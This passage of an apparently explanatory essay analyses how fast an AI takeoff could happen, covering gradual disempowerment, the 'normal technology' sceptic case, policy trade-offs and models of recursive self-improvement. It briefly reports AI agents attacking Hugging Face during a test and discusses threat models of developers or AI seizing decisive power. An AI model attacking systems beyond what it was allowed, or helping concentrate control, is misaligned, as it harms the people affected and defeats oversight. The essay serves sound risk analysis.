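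The leader could keep its three-year lead if it made all its discoveries itself and kept them secret, because its own research would speed up as well. But if 90% of its new ideas came from public research, its rivals would have them too, and its lead would shrink quickly. Kokotajlo still thought that if a takeoff lasted several years, a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably gain a decisive advantage. The company might take over a government through lobbying and political campaigns, without having to defeat it in a war.

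One commenter suggested that a lead in ideas might matter more than a lead in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that this might be a better model. If so, the danger depends mainly on how much of its research the leading company can keep secret, and a company that uses its best models only internally would be more worrying than one that is simply a few months ahead.

### Whether people would act in time

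In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson replies that people can study a gradual harm as it develops and use AI to help them deal with it, whereas by the time an AI takeover is obvious, it may be too late to respond. He therefore thinks most of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait.

Davidson also doubts that humanity as a whole would lose its economic power. If AI does all the work, the income goes by default to the people who own it. If AI systems somehow earned their own wages, governments could tax them at more than 50%. He thinks it much more likely that a few owners and officials would gain power over everyone else. This group would be small enough to reach an agreement, and its members would have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were about to lose control. He guesses that if researchers solved alignment, a future in which nobody kept any power would be about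 ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

This is a good objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but people who own no shares and hold no office would lose most of their influence either way.

Davidson doesn't accept that handing over decisions is necessarily bad, because people are often selfish and incompetent, and an aligned AI might run courts and budgets much better. On this view, whether the fifteen-year handover ends badly would depend mostly on whether the AI is aligned. But if people wrongly believed it was aligned, the country in the table would have no practical way to correct the mistake.

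Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which one harm makes another worse, but not how people might resist. Jedlička expects conflict to begin before AI is powerful enough to take over, because people act on what they expect. A bank can fail just because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of losing control to AI could produce mass movements long before anyone loses it. Such movements might stop or redirect AI development, though the conflict could be dangerous in itself.

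Kulveit and colleagues doubt that resistance would be enough, since a state that doesn't need its citizens' work or taxes has less reason to give in to them. Each side may be right about a different stage. A general strike in year 3 of the fifteen-year handover could halt the country, but one in year 15 might barely affect the government. This is a reason not to follow Davidson's advice to wait, because the harms may be clearest when people can do the least about them.

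### How speed changes each risk

A slower takeoff makes some risks smaller and others larger:

| Risk | Effect of a slower takeoff | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A new model fails in an unfamiliar way | Smaller | It differs less from models that researchers have studied |
| One reckless project causes a disaster | Smaller | Outsiders have time to notice and stop it |
| One developer dominates | Probably smaller | Rivals have time to catch up |
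| Unemployment causes unrest before superintelligence arrives | Larger | Weaker AI replaces many workers first |
| People ignore warnings | Larger | Each year without a disaster makes them seem alarmist |
| Safety plans go out of date | Larger | Society changes a great deal before anyone needs them |
| Accidents and misuse | Uncertain | More developers have dangerous AI, but defences improve |
| People gradually lose influence | Uncertain | The losses have longer to build up, but people have longer to respond |

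A slow takeoff reduces the sudden, irreversible risks that Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared most. Unrest and outdated plans are serious, but people can usually recover from them. A slow takeoff therefore still seems safer overall, if people use the time.

A fast takeoff might not prevent gradual disempowerment either. Christiano wrote that the problems he described would be worse if progress were faster. In a very fast takeoff, he expected the same basic problems to occur inside a single AI laboratory instead of across the world. If AI became good enough at all the work in the table at the same time, a government under pressure from its rivals might take all six steps in two years. Unlike the slower country, it could still call on former auditors and judges, but its citizens might not have had an election in that time.

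The danger would also continue after takeoff. Even if a six-month takeoff ended with a superintelligence that did what people asked, that system would be better than people at almost every job, and they would still have to decide which jobs to keep for themselves.

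## The case that no fast takeoff is coming

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that decades usually pass between AI becoming able to do a job and actually doing it. Most people who fear a takeoff assume this gap will be short. By "normal" Narayanan and Kapoor mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world thoroughly but slowly. They expect AI to keep becoming more capable, and they accept that its methods might improve suddenly. They still reject fast takeoff scenarios because they think better methods don't change the world until people build products from them and reorganise their work around those products.

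### From a better model to a changed economy

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish AI methods, such as language models, from applications, the products companies build with them, and from adoption, the use of those products. Adoption is slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. The medical software company Epic built a tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in Epic's own tests, partly because it took into account whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. After a failure like that, hospitals have good reason to test the next tool slowly.

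The need for safety also slows the development of applications. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours, because losing a practice game harms nobody. Self-driving cars also improve by practising, but they took more than two decades to develop because developers had to keep each round of practice on real roads safe.

Organisations have to change too. When electricity arrived, factory owners replaced their steam engines with electric ones and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after owners redesigned factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Early use of AI was similarly shallow. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but workers used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

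Narayanan updated the argument in July 2026 in a conference keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* He thinks the reorganisation of work has hardly begun, even in software. Writing code was only about a third of a software engineer's job, which also included deciding what to build and making sure it worked. If AI wrote the code instantly and nothing else changed, engineers would finish projects 1.5 times as fast.

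AI's unreliability is another obstacle. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed at the same 70% of tasks every time, or it might fail unpredictably on any task. A company can automate much more with the first kind of agent. Narayanan's team found that over about two years of new models, accuracy rose sharply but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

Adoption was still uneven in November 2026. In *AI #193*, Zvi quotes an estimate that only about half of Fortune 500 companies had adopted AI, and an OpenAI employee who still met Fortune 100 companies that used no coding agents. A large European logistics company blamed German works councils, which represent employees, for its inability to use AI. But Cisco planned to have two people rewrite 98% of its old code within two years. If that works, the comparison with electricity may be too pessimistic. AI can do some of the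 work of introducing AI, whereas an electric motor couldn't help a factory owner redesign the factory, though companies that need a works council's consent would still have to get it.

### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, disputed Good's idea in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". In a summary quoted in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet argues that no intelligence is truly general, and that a brain is one part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture. He says people are at present limited by their environment, not their brains. In a passage quoted by Mind Matters (2018), he adds that none of the billions of human brains that have existed designed an intelligence greater than itself.

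The argument that intelligent machines are designed by civilisations rather than individual brains is a good one against a single isolated machine that redesigns itself. It is much weaker against an AI company, which already has thousands of researchers, shared knowledge and large computers. If the argument is right, adding hundreds of thousands of artificial researchers to a civilisation might well speed it up.

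Chollet has a better argument in the AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*. He accepts that recursive self-improvement happens, but says it doesn't usually lead to an explosion, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck. Whether AI research has a bottleneck, such as computing power, that is tight enough to prevent an explosion is an empirical question.

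Chollet also doubted that larger models would learn to handle unfamiliar problems. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* (2025), he said that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". When he and his colleagues presented the ARC-AGI-2 test in May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on it. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, which runs the tests. Chollet could reply that the gains came from methods other than pretraining. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he expected the field to move towards systems that adapt to new problems. That reply might defend his claim about pretraining, but it gives no reason to expect slow progress.

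Yann LeCun, a pioneer of current AI methods and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that systems based on large language models will never rival human intelligence. According to To Vima, he has compared their intelligence to a cat's. That comparison no longer makes sense for intellectual work. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in November 2026. LeCun could still be right that language models will never match people at everything, for example at handling the physical world. But AI could speed up AI research without matching people at everything.

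Other sceptics responded to Anthropic's June 2026 report on AI that builds itself. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, who wrote that the big companies were "jumping on the ‘recursive self-improvement’ hype train". Giansiracusa thought the amount of code AI was writing showed that it was helpful, but not that it had made "a great leap". He expected AI to keep progressing, possibly faster.

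Giansiracusa was right that the amount of code is a poor measure of progress. Anthropic's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier, but METR later estimated that the company's progress had sped up by slightly less than a factor of two. Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, note that an independent measure, Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Still, the near doubling METR estimated is a large change and makes Riedl's dismissal harder to defend. Giansiracusa also saw "zero chance" of a slowdown, but by late November both OpenAI and Anthropic had delayed training.

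### AI that needs no customers

Slow adoption may not prevent a fast takeoff, because an AI company can use a new model for its own research without persuading any customer to buy it. Fist and Khan write that companies appear to use their best models internally for weeks to months before releasing them. In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that within a year or two, automation would increase each leading lab's effective workforce from thousands to hundreds of thousands.

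Forecasters who expect a fast takeoff mainly reply that AI will start improving itself. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that this loop of self-improvement will begin within two to ten years. The group expects the resulting models to be so capable that the sceptics' calculations about what AI can't do will no longer matter.

AI can also affect the outside world before anyone there adopts it. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that an attacker can cause harm without the slow process of organisational adoption. Their 2025 essay had said that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, not development. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which is evidence against that earlier claim.

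Narayanan argues that self-improvement in a laboratory wouldn't automatically lead to the other outcomes people fear. In his keynote, he separates four achievements that people often treat as one: AI that builds its successor, AI with humanlike abilities, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. An AI might build its successor just by trying many small changes and keeping those that worked, which he calls "glorified hyperparameter search" (hyperparameter search is the automatic tuning of a model's settings). Replacing the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers would be a far greater achievement. He expects AI to improve quickly at work that a computer can check, such as making models run faster, and much more slowly at work that requires judgment.

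Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues tested that judgment in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026). They gave AI agents the main questions from two unpublished papers and had the researchers who wrote those papers grade the results. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8, according to MIT Technology Review, and had six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The graders firmly rejected both of the agents' papers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, reports that the agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and spent less than half their budget. When AI reviewers pointed out problems, the agents added caveats instead of trying another approach. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol failed in the opposite way, according to R&D World, by spending its whole $3,000 in just over two days, with about 100 hours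 left.

The experiment shows that agents lacked important research skills in the summer of 2026, but it covered only two papers. The graders knew that AI had written the results and may have preferred their own approaches. Developers have since released stronger models. A company also doesn't need agents that can do everything, because its human researchers can supply the judgment while the agents do the rest.

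Narayanan says that "AI as Normal Technology" describes AI's effects "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern, so his evidence about adoption can't rule out such a break. It does give a reason to expect slow economic change as long as AI resembles past technologies, and some reason to expect delays after a break.

### Which limits still hold

Some of the sceptics' claims about what AI can't do now look wrong. In July 2026, Narayanan said language models seemed "nowhere close" to the great moments of insight in which scientists connect distant fields, apart from a few possible exceptions in narrow areas. Zvi reports in *AI #189* that OpenAI published solutions that autumn to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of three hours of computing per question. These results and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis have made Narayanan's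 claim out of date for mathematics. They don't undermine his distinction between work that a computer can check and work that it can't, because computers can check mathematical proofs. But companies can also check parts of AI research automatically.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events. They thought good forecasters were already close to the limit set by chance. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, according to AFP. But Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* found a statistical tie between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals had led by 20 points per question in spring 2025. The prediction has held so far for the best human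 teams, though it looks doubtful for individuals. If AI stays level with those teams for several years, that would support their idea of a limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This makes it hard to believe that people are already near the limit of persuasiveness. But it doesn't refute the exact prediction, because people often give to charity willingly, a point Narayanan and Kapoor had made about an earlier experiment.

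The limits outside computing have held up better. Narayanan notes that clinical trials often need thousands of people and 10 to 15 years. If a new drug takes three years to design and 12 to test, using AI to make the design work 100 times as fast would cut the total from 15 years to just over 12. AI could still increase the number of new drugs each year by designing more of them and choosing better candidates. Governments could also shorten some trials by changing the rules, but a trial would still have to run for five years to show that a drug is safe for that long.

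Construction is slow too. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, the interviewer, Mounk, recalls someone now famous in Silicon Valley pointing at a green field in 2017 and predicting that robots would be building skyscrapers there within 18 months. Mounk said California's housing crisis was as bad as ever in 2026. Laws also take time to change, and AI may add to the delay. Narayanan points out that AI has made lawsuits easier to file, which creates more work for lawyers.

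These limits make it unlikely that AI would transform medicine or cities within months. They are weaker evidence against a fast takeoff in software, and they can slow defences as well as benefits. In December 2026, the US government and companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. In *AI #197*, Zvi connects the warning to AI's growing ability to break things in unexpected ways. A newly discovered weakness can expose banks and hospitals everywhere at once, but each has to update its own systems.

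### The cost of preparing for the wrong future

If the sceptics are right, governments should concentrate on how people use AI, and could regulate it industry by industry, as they do with cars and aircraft. Narayanan and Kapoor think markets will help, because unsafe products often fail. They cite the self-driving car company Waymo, which was cautious and did well, and its more aggressive rival Cruise, which lost its licence and fell behind. Companies would give each AI system only the access it needs, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to pay more attention to inequality, surveillance and the concentration of power.

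Their main recommendation is resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments would help hospitals, schools and power grids find and fix weaknesses in their software. They would improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA and protect whistleblowers. Most of these measures would be useful however fast AI develops.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose what they call nonproliferation, rules that restrict who can have powerful AI, such as licences or bans on open models. If thousands of products depended on a few permitted models, a flaw in one model could affect them all. Defenders might lose access to tools that determined attackers could build for themselves. The rules might also delay the spread of powerful AI by only a few months, since open models are so close behind the leading ones.

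They compare such rules with the US government's attempts to restrict encryption. The government limited exports of encryption, proposed giving itself access to private messages and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If officials had succeeded, they might have prevented some crimes but also kept much of that industry from developing.

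If the sceptics are right, slowing the development of new models should do much less harm than restricting access to them. Narayanan thinks current models could transform the economy over a couple of decades even if they never improved. In that case, a three-month delay to the next model would do little economic harm, because most companies would still be learning to use the last one. The delay could do more harm in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can use a better model immediately.

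Fist and Khan look for policies that would do little harm if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. They want governments to learn more about automated AI research and to develop ways to verify a slowdown before anyone needs one. If a slowdown became necessary, companies could move staff and chips from automated research to safety work and to spreading useful AI. They warn that politicians who wait for a crisis may choose cruder measures, such as a recently proposed ban on AI data centres.

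The policies differ greatly in what they would cost if governments prepared for the wrong future:

| Policy | If AI changes the world slowly | If a fast takeoff comes |
|---|---|---|
| Fix weak software in hospitals and power grids | Prevents ordinary attacks | Helps, if the work starts early enough |
| Put evaluators inside AI companies | Costs little and improves the evidence | Gives outsiders an early warning |
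| Make new models wait 90 days before doing AI research | Delays some useful progress | Gives people time to examine each model |
| License only a few companies to build powerful AI | Reduces competition and weakens defenders | Makes developers easier to monitor |
| Encourage open models | Spreads benefits and helps defenders | Puts dangerous models beyond recall |

Narayanan and Kapoor don't think governments can choose between these futures by multiplying probabilities by harms, because estimates of AI risk often differ by orders of magnitude. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, in either future. The policies in the first two rows meet that standard easily, and the 90-day wait comes close. The last two don't, because each does the most damage in the future the other is designed for.

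They acknowledge that encouraging open models could make a superintelligence harder to control, but they still recommend doing it cautiously while governments prepare to change course if AI develops differently than expected. That plan is reasonable if takeoff is slow, but in a six-month takeoff, governments might recognise their mistake only after millions of people had downloaded the models.

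## Would automated AI research keep accelerating?

The time governments would have to correct such a mistake depends largely on how fast AI improves once it does most AI research. Progress would probably speed up at first, because companies would have far more researchers. After that, it could keep accelerating as better AI did better research, or slow down as improvements became harder to find.

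The first increase in research labour could be very large. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that a model produces about 500,000 on a research task that would take a person up to eight hours. If AI matched top researchers while using as much computing power per task as today's models, OpenAI's chips could do the work of roughly 20 million such researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies employ. The true number could be ten times higher or lower.

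In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson warn that the effective number of researchers could be much smaller at first. The first AI able to automate all AI research might need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do only as much as a few thousand people.

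### How the feedback loop works

Automated AI researchers look for better software, which includes algorithms, training data and code. Better software lets the same chips run more of these researchers, or smarter ones, which then find the next improvement. Most analyses hold the number of chips constant, because new chips take years to design and manufacture, while a company can use better software almost immediately.

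Eth and Davidson illustrate the loop with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. The next doubling will take more papers, because the easy ideas are gone. Progress speeds up if it takes three papers, which the two researchers finish in a month and a half, but slows down if it takes six, which they need three months to write.

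Each time the workforce doubles, progress accelerates if the next doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last, and fades if it takes more than twice as much. Progress stays steady only if the work exactly doubles.

Researchers express this with a number called r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles once. For one doubling of efficiency, cumulative effort must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), and each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Twice as many researchers share that work, so, if they never duplicate one another's efforts:

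Time for the next doubling / time for the last doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2

At r = 1.5, each doubling takes 1.59 times as much work as the last and therefore 0.79 times as long. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 2.38 times as much work and 1.19 times as long. The table shows how quickly the difference builds up if the first doubling takes six months.

| Doubling | Months at r = 0.8 | Months at r = 1 | Months at r = 1.5 |
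|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2nd | 7.1 | 6 | 4.8 |
| 3rd | 8.5 | 6 | 3.8 |
| 5th | 12 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 10th | 28.5 | 6 | 0.75 |
| All ten together | 148 | 60 | 26 |

Ten doublings make software about 1,000 times as efficient. That takes just over two years at r = 1.5, five years at r = 1 and more than 12 years at r = 0.8. Taken literally, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 29 months at r = 1.5, but r would fall as software approached its physical limits.

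Researchers duplicate one another's work, and some steps have to wait for others. Davidson and Tom Houlden allow for this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They guess that doubling the number of researchers working in parallel raises the pace of software research by only about 23%. With that figure, each software doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last at r = 1.5, and 1.05 times as long at r = 0.8. Progress still accelerates above r = 1 and slows below it, but much more gradually.

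An r below 1 doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff either. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.7 and the initial jump in labour has cut the first doubling to one month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but the software still becomes about 30 times as efficient in ten months.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast human research effort has grown. Ho and Whitfill did this for three fields and, according to Chan and colleagues, got central estimates from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean acceleration. But the 90% ranges were wide, at 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models. Only the range for language models stays above 1 and so excludes a fade.

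Chan and colleagues averaged these results to estimate how full automation would change the pace of progress. Software improvements now double training efficiency about every four and a half months. Using the averages, they calculate that each further doubling would take 76% as long as the last, and that after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today. They assume that r stays the same and that nothing else slows progress.

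Their result depends on more than r. The averages they used imply that doubling the number of researchers makes research 2.6 times as fast, as if working at the same time made each researcher more productive. If doubling the number of researchers only doubled the speed, the tenfold acceleration would take about two years at the same r. If it made research 23% faster, which is Forethought's figure, the acceleration would take about six years. But the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out the initial jump when millions of AI researchers begin work.

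The data have other problems. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who published papers in each field, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields. Computing power also grew rapidly over the same period, and some methods, such as the transformer design behind current language models, help much more at large scale. Some of the apparent research success may therefore have come from extra computing power, in which case the true r is lower. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them would raise r.

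Davidson and Houlden tried to correct for such problems. They started from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and doubled it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces smarter models. They raised it to 4 for improvements made after training. They lowered it to 3 because there would be no additional chips for experiments, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer be finding methods for ever larger computers, and to 1.2 because returns would worsen over time. They put the chance of acceleration after the initial jump at about 60%.

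Each adjustment is partly a guess. Without the one for smarter models, the same calculation would give about 0.6, and progress would fade. Whether AI research keeps accelerating may therefore depend on how much a smarter researcher contributes compared with two ordinary ones, and there is little data on that.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Researchers need chips to test ideas as well as time to think of them. If a company gained millions of automated researchers but no additional chips, most might have nothing to run their experiments on. They could partly make up for this by choosing experiments more carefully, or by testing ideas on small models and predicting how they would work on large ones.

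*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. As computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies switched heavily to computing, as buyers do when they can easily replace one input with another. For each 1% rise in pay relative to the price of computing, they used about 2.6% more computing per employee. Any figure above 1% means that research labor can replace computing well enough for an intelligence explosion to remain possible.

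Whitfill and Wu then measured computing instead by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best models. Those models had grown so much that each experiment became more expensive, even though computing became cheaper. By this measure the figure was about zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An explosion would then be possible only if ideas became so much easier to find that human researchers could cause one without AI. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible.

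Their data can't show which measure is right. They had only 27 observations and no record of how much computing most companies used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the companies used for training. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, although the second measure is supposed to track it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing for experiments as for final training runs in 2024, which is far more than a third even if the definitions differ.

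Economists often assume something in between, where each input matters in proportion to what companies spend on it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. On that assumption, r for labour alone is a third of the original figure, and Ho and Whitfill's estimates fall to between 0.4 and 0.6. Ho and Whitfill made a similar adjustment and also got results below 1.

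A shortage of chips might still leave room for very fast progress. Davidson's blog post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a formula in which more thinking can only partly make up for a lack of chips. Under this formula, even an unlimited supply of vastly superhuman AI researchers could improve software no more than about 30 times as fast as today. Progress would eventually stop accelerating, but at that limit, a year of software progress at today's pace would take about 12 days.

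### Tasks that only people can do

AI may also remain bad at some parts of research. Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much a program gains when one part of it runs faster, shows how much those parts would matter:

Overall speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

If 10% of research time goes to tasks only people can do, and AI does everything else 100 times as fast, research as a whole goes about nine times as fast. However fast the AI becomes, the overall speed-up can't exceed ten times, because the human tasks still take a tenth of the original time.

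The human share of the work needn't stay the same, though. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets out a model in which better technology gets more research out of each chip and also reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. The second effect raises the maximum speed-up. If people start with 20% of the work and each new generation of AI halves their share, the maximum rises from 5 times to 10, then 20, then 40. If AI becomes cheaper to run but never learns the remaining tasks, the maximum stays at 5.

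*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) considers research on chips as well as software and reaches a related conclusion. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, automating both kinds of research fast enough could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks resist automation. There is no good evidence on which tasks those will be or how much they will slow research.

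Feedback loops can also support one another. Better AI earns more money, which buys more chips, which make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues build on the same theory and show that the strengths of the loops add up. If acceleration needs a total strength above 1, a software loop of 0.6 and an economic loop of 0.5 would each fade alone, but together they would make progress accelerate. The economic loop is slower because companies have to build data centres and find power for them. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition ended at least 20 American data centre projects.

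Choosing what to work on may be the hardest part of research to automate. Anthropic tested this using 129 research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Anthropic reports that its best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. These figures overstate the models' ability because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a mistake. Another Claude model also judged the answers. The improvement between models is more informative than either figure, but it concerns the next step in a project, not which project to start.

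Anthropic argues that AI could greatly speed up research even without good judgment, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That is plausible for improving an existing method. But if the next hundred small improvements depend on one rare idea, people might still have to find that idea first.

### Long training runs and missing data

Training a leading model can take three months or more. The simple formula for r leaves this out because it treats progress as continuous. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) argues that the "generation time", the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, is crucial. Progress can approach infinity by a fixed date, as the simplest equations predict, only if the generation time shrinks quickly towards zero. He thinks this is very unlikely.

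Progress could still accelerate enormously even if generations of AI didn't arrive any sooner. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the four generations in a year improve AI by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16. AI would be 1,024 times better after a year. Long training runs might therefore make a takeoff proceed in larger jumps without making it slow. Ord worries that such jumps would take away the chance to learn from models of intermediate ability, which iterative deployment relies on.

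Companies can also shorten the loop by improving a model repeatedly after its main training, and more efficient methods can shorten the training itself. Davidson and Houlden's main conclusions stayed the same when they added model retraining to their simulations.

Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could plausibly go through several phases. Progress would accelerate while AI replaced the slow human steps in the research loop, continue at a steady but very high rate once the loop couldn't get any shorter, and level off as AI approached some limit. He adds that progress wouldn't have to keep accelerating to be dangerous. If automation made research ten times as fast and then had no further effect, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

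A shortage of data could also slow the loop. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can instead learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. Much of AI research can be checked this way too, since an agent can change some training code and measure whether it runs faster. Checking an answer in biology, by contrast, often requires slow and expensive experiments.

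AI might therefore improve very quickly at making AI efficient and more slowly at most other work. Cunningham and colleagues call this an acceleration in narrow capabilities and think it is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could also be brief, because a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. A narrow acceleration could still be dangerous, because programming skill also helps with cyberattacks, and a very capable narrow system might discover methods that let AI learn everything else more efficiently.

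### Forecasts of takeoff length

In 2023, Davidson's median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs to being able to do all of them. He gave roughly a one in four chance that it would take less than a year. His model included growing investment and better chips as well as automated research.

The forecast he published with Houlden in 2025 is about what happens after AI can fully automate AI research. They ran many simulations with different values for the initial speed-up, r and the room left for improvement. In about 60% of them, better software alone produced at least three years of AI progress, at the recent pace, within one year. In about 20%, it produced at least ten years' worth. Three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT. Forethought doesn't expect 30 years of progress in one year unless someone finds a fundamentally new approach to AI.

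The AI Futures Project expects a faster takeoff. In *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in 2025, AI goes from superhuman programming to superintelligence in less than a year. The group relied less on r and instead estimated how long human researchers would need to reach each milestone unaided, then how much AI would speed them up. If people would need 20 years for a step and AI makes research 40 times as fast, the step takes six months. Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the group's median.

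| Forecast | Starting point | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson, 2023 | AI can do 20% of jobs | AI can do all jobs about three years later |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | AI is superhuman at programming | Superintelligence in less than a year |
| Forethought, 2025 | AI can do all AI research | About a 60% chance of three years' progress in one, and 20% of ten years' |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | AI does all AI research | Tenfold pace after about 18 months, if r holds |

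These forecasts differ less than they seem. Davidson's three years start long before full automation, so they could end with an explosion lasting only a few months. Forethought and the AI Futures Project both think a year of extremely rapid progress is quite possible, and disagree mainly about how rapid it would be.

Other forecasters were more sceptical. In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, AI experts gave a median 20% chance that a broad measure of AI progress would triple in speed by 2029. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave 8%. Both figures look low now that METR has calculated that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled, though that calculation covered only one company and used a different measure.

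### What the companies measure

AI companies can see the feedback loop directly, and some have published figures about it. At Anthropic, as mentioned earlier, AI writes over 80% of the code, and the share of lightly supervised work rose from 1% to 26%. These figures don't measure how valuable the work was, and AI may have taken over the easiest parts.

In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with its model Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was four times as much. People find it hard to judge what they would have done without a tool they use all day, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

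In a more objective test, Claude tries to speed up code that trains a small model. In May 2025, Anthropic's best model made the code about three times as fast. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But someone else had already chosen the goal and the measure of success, and choosing those is often a large part of research.

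Chan and colleagues report that OpenAI's staff use AI in practically every part of the company, but that its model GPT-6 still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days. Agents are probably much better at some kinds of research work than at others. Even a good record of how often they succeed would be hard to interpret, because staff choose which tasks to hand over. The success rate could rise because staff learn what agents are good at, even if the agents don't improve, or it could fall because staff trust them with harder work.

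Doubling an AI agent's success rate can much more than double the time it saves. Suppose a task would take a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour whether it succeeds or not. At a 25% success rate, handing over the task saves 15 minutes on average. At 50%, it saves an hour. Agents could therefore improve steadily for a long time with little effect on research and then suddenly become very useful.

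### Why more output need not mean faster progress

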